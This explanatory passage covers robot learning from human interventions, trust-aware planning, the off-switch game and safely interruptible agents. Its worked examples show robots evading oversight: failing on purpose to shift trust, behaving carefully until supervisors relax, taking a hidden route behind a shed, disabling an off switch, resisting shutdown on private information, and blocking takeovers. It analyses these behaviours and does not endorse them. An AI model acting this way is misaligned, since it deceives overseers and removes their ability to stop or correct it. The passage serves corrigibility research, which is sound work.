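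The training data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for imitation learning. A reinforcement learning method that received a reward of −1 for each disengagement, similar to RLIF's penalty, averaged 2.0 metres. But Kahn and colleagues couldn't reproduce the competing methods exactly, partly because many of them add random movements during data collection.

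In another test, the robot drove a 1.3 km route, trained on the new data and drove the same route again. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which means about 13 disengagements on the first drive and 6 on the second. This is weak evidence of improvement on other routes, because the counts are small and the robot had already seen this one.

The planner controls only the robot's direction, so it can't avoid disengagements by standing still. If it also controlled the speed, stopping could be its best plan, because with α = 0 the cost doesn't reward progress.

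### Letting a learned agent step in first

A second program can also predict when the robot needs help and provide it before a person has to. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one for a robot arm. It estimates a value V that rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and steps in when V has stopped rising. This resembles the progress gate, but here the rule triggers a correction instead of predicting a person's. With ΔV for the change in value at each step, the program measures

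$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

The published threshold is equivalent to having the program intervene when the predicted R reaches zero. If V has been flat for eight steps, every term in the sum is positive and the program intervenes. If V rose by 0.02 on each of seven steps and then fell by 0.05, R is still negative, so the single drop doesn't trigger an intervention.

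The program then searches its memory for the most similar past difficulty and steers the arm towards a good state that followed it. Across five tasks, this reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone to 14.6%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test runs per method, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The program finished learning to intervene before the robot's training began, so it can't adjust as the robot improves. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training which of three controllers to use: the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or a task-specific program that combines movement and gripper commands. The agent receives the task reward minus penalties for each use of the last two controllers and for running any controller for long.

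A reliable helper can hide the robot's progress because the robot rarely acts alone. The agent therefore regularly makes the robot work without the helpers, and for longer periods if the robot does well. In a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

People rarely had to take over, but the robot had help for 56% of its training steps, nearly all from the automated controllers. In tests on two tasks, the success rate fell to zero without the task-specific program. Choosing controllers at random with fixed probabilities still gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for learned choices. Much of the reduction in human takeovers therefore depends on a program that somebody has to prepare, and the intervention rate doesn't include that work.

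### Trust as a hidden state

The robot's behaviour can also change how willing its supervisor is to step in. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) includes this effect in planning by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with the person's trust as a hidden state. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates these probabilities from what the person does.

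*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models how a person's trust in the robot changes with events such as the robot's successes and failures, and separately models the probability of a takeover at each level of trust.

Suppose a trusting supervisor takes over at the ledge 10% of the time and a wary one 80%. If the robot considers both types equally likely and the supervisor does not take over, the robot's estimate of the probability that the supervisor is trusting rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

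The robot can use this belief to plan. Suppose it is bad at crossing this ledge and averages −10 points when it crosses alone, but gets 5 points when the supervisor takes over. The expected score for crossing is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.5 with a trusting supervisor and 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 with a wary one. If the robot has to cross, making a trusting supervisor wary first raises its expected score for the crossing by 10.5 points.

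Similarly, the robot in the 2018 study handled low-risk objects first to build trust, but sometimes failed on purpose to adjust that trust and improve the team's results. Maximising trust alone didn't always give the best performance. However, a deliberate failure misleads the person about what the robot can do, and a plain warning that the next task is difficult might work as well.

Planning around the supervisor's trust is riskier if the robot's reward is wrong. The delivery robot whose reward leaves out falls values the ledge at 9 and the long route at 8, and it avoids the ledge only because the supervisor stops it there half the time. If a few careful deliveries would reduce the chance of a stop to 10%, the ledge would then be worth 8.1, so the robot has a reason to deliver carefully until the supervisor relaxes and then take the ledge.

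### When fewer interventions mean a better agent

If interventions become rarer, the agent may have improved, or the person may be noticing less. Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 serious mistakes in 100 deliveries and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so there are 18 interventions. The number would fall to 9 if the robot made half as many mistakes, or if it still made 20 and the supervisor caught only 45% of them.

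The number of interventions is a fair measure of how well an agent behaves only if the same behaviour in the same situation always has the same chance of causing an intervention, worse behaviour has a higher chance, and the situations are equally difficult. Luo and colleagues set a weaker condition for RLIF, that bad actions draw more interventions than good ones. This condition doesn't make two counts comparable, because it could hold for both an attentive supervisor and one who misses half the mistakes.

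Intervention rates can vary widely even within one research group's results. In both UniIntervene papers, HIL-SERL wiped a whiteboard successfully in 85% of trials, but people controlled 30.5% of its training steps in the first paper and 63.1% in *UniIntervene++*. The papers don't explain the difference, which could come from the operator, the training budget or the setup. UniIntervene's intervention rates for this task and for inserting a tube are identical in the two papers. If the researchers reused the earlier figures, part of UniIntervene++'s measured advantage could come from changed conditions.

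Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that disengagement counts are a contentious way to compare systems. Their supervisor had a fixed list of failures to watch for, which should make decisions to intervene more consistent than a general instruction to help would. Final tests in which the robot works alone, like those in the UniIntervene papers, avoid this problem if the success criterion is clear.

### The off-switch game

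The robot might also be able to prevent the supervisor from intervening at all. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when it would gain by leaving them in control. The robot wants what the person wants, but is unsure what an action is worth to them. It has three choices:

- Act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the off switch.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.
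- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who knows the action's value and never errs allows it only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

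This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. That limit equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts, so here it should defer only to a person who errs less often than it would. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only if e is below 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

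More generally, let U be the action's value and π(U) the probability that the person allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ, the robot's expected gain from deferring to the person over the better of acting and switching itself off, is never negative if the person is perfectly rational. With such a person, Δ is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision then gives it useful information. If people pressed the switch at random, Δ would never be positive.

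*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about the action's value and lets the chance of error depend on whether the action is good or bad. If the person stops a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 6e₁ − 4e₂. Raising e₁ lowers this value more than raising e₂ by the same amount, because the action is more likely to be good.

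### What a wrong estimate of human error does

Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5 points on average. A robot that estimates the error rate at 50% values deferring at only 1 point, so it acts at once for 2 points and averages 3 points less than if it had deferred. If the person errs half the time but the robot estimates 10%, it defers and averages 1 point, which is 1 less than it would get by acting at once.

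A robot that is overconfident about its action can bypass the person, just as it can when it has too little confidence in the person. If the robot knows that the person errs 10% of the time but wrongly thinks the action is 95% likely to be good, it values acting at 9 and deferring at 8.5. It therefore bypasses the person, even though acting is really worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.

A robot can also misjudge a person's error rate by measuring it on low-stakes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with Boltzmann choice, so people err less when more is at stake. At β = 0.1, a person errs 48% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but 27% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. A robot that assumes the 48% rate for the larger decision will act without consulting the person, even though deferring is worth 3.3 points and acting is worth 2.

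If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π′ is how quickly the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. When the robot is unsure of the action's value, the first term rewards deferring to someone who responds to that value. The second term is the loss if corrections were unrelated to that value.

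A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes worse choices about which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections and alternatives

The game assumes that the robot's list of possible rewards includes the right one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if every reward the delivery robot considers makes the ledge route worth at least 1, it will interpret any command to stop as a mistake and gain nothing by waiting for permission, however uncertain it is about the exact value. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that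 one small, verified module works correctly.

In the original game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this concern and adds that an agent has less incentive to defer if it is overconfident or the person is irrational.

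In practice, the robot may know things the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues (2025) found that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Suppose only the robot knows the ledge is dry. It can predict that the supervisor will stop it out of caution, so in this case waiting for permission may be worth less than going ahead. This can happen even if the supervisor is careful and reasons well from what they can see.

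*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent learning a person's goals will shut down when it should, but only under several conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers an agent that estimates what a person wants from what they communicate. It shows that if the person's rationality is limited, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

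*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a design that gives the agent several separate utilities in a fixed order of priority and penalises moves that permanently remove future options. The design does not rely on the agent being uncertain about what people want. If keeping the off switch working has a higher priority than the task, a robot will not disable the switch for any number of delivery points. If disabling it instead carried an ordinary penalty of 5 points, a robot that expected to gain 6 would disable it. Nayebi's design does require the designer to specify correctly what counts as a working switch.

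### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Even a robot that never considers its off switch may learn to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has this property, and that a similar algorithm called Sarsa needs only a small change. The two update their values as follows:

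$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning learns as if the agent will always act optimally from then on, so it does not account for the possibility that somebody will change the agent's behaviour. Sarsa instead uses the action the agent actually takes next, which may be one the supervisor forced on it.

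Suppose the delivery robot's reward again leaves out falls, and the supervisor stops it on the open ledge half the time, which gives a return of 0. A third route follows the ledge behind a shed, where nobody can see the robot, and is worth 8.5 under the faulty reward. With γ = 1, Q-learning values the open ledge at 9, the value of crossing without a stop. Sarsa averages 9 and 0 to get 4.5, so a robot trained with Sarsa goes behind the shed.

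One way to correct Sarsa is to update it with the action the robot would have chosen rather than the one it was forced to take. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) informally describes a similar remedy for agents that plan with a model. After an interruption, the agent updates as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In the example, the robot would record 9 for the open ledge even when the supervisor stopped it.

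*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the more general case in which the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose. Whether an algorithm adapts to the change depends on what information its updates use. The table applies several update rules to the delivery example.

| Learning rule | Learned value of the open ledge | Route the robot takes |
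|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with the stop recorded as a separate action | 9 | Open ledge |
| Sarsa, using the robot's own choice of next action | 9 | Open ledge |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | 4.5 | Behind the shed |
| Q-learning, with the stop recorded as a result of the robot's own move | 4.5 | Behind the shed |
| Choosing whichever policy earned the most in total | 4.5 | Behind the shed |

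Even Q-learning depends on accurate records. If the log lists a stopped delivery as the robot choosing to continue and earning nothing, the algorithm learns that continuing earns nothing. An algorithm that compares the total rewards of whole policies also adapts to interruptions, because those totals include every delivery the supervisor stopped.

A delivery robot that doesn't learn from interruptions stays where its supervisor can stop it, but if it is stopped at a ledge, it will try the ledge again on the next delivery. LaND and RLIF let the robot learn from its mistake by treating interventions as something to avoid. But the robot can avoid an intervention either by taking a longer route or by going behind a shed, where the supervisor can't see it. If it learns only from interventions, it can't tell which of these routes the supervisor would approve of. To tell them apart, it needs to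 be visible everywhere or have other evidence of what the supervisor wants.

An agent that ignores interruptions when it plans also has no incentive to preserve its off switch. Suppose the switch's cable lies across a robot's path. Driving over the cable would disable the switch, and the robot loses 0.1 points if it drives around. A Q-learning robot that expects to act optimally whether or not the switch works will drive over the cable. In the off-switch game, a robot whose supervisor errs 10% of the time gains 3 points from being able to defer to the supervisor, so it will take the detour.

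How designers count human effort can create a similar problem. UniIntervene's stated objective penalises every step at which a person intervenes. A robot that optimised this objective directly would gain from blocking takeovers as well as from making them unnecessary. The actual method trains the robot on the task reward and leaves takeovers available. *UniIntervene++* treats a human takeover as an override outside the agent's set of choices and adds no separate penalty for it to the agent's reward. The agent can still learn to avoid takeovers that reduce its task reward, so the override also has to be physically beyond its control.
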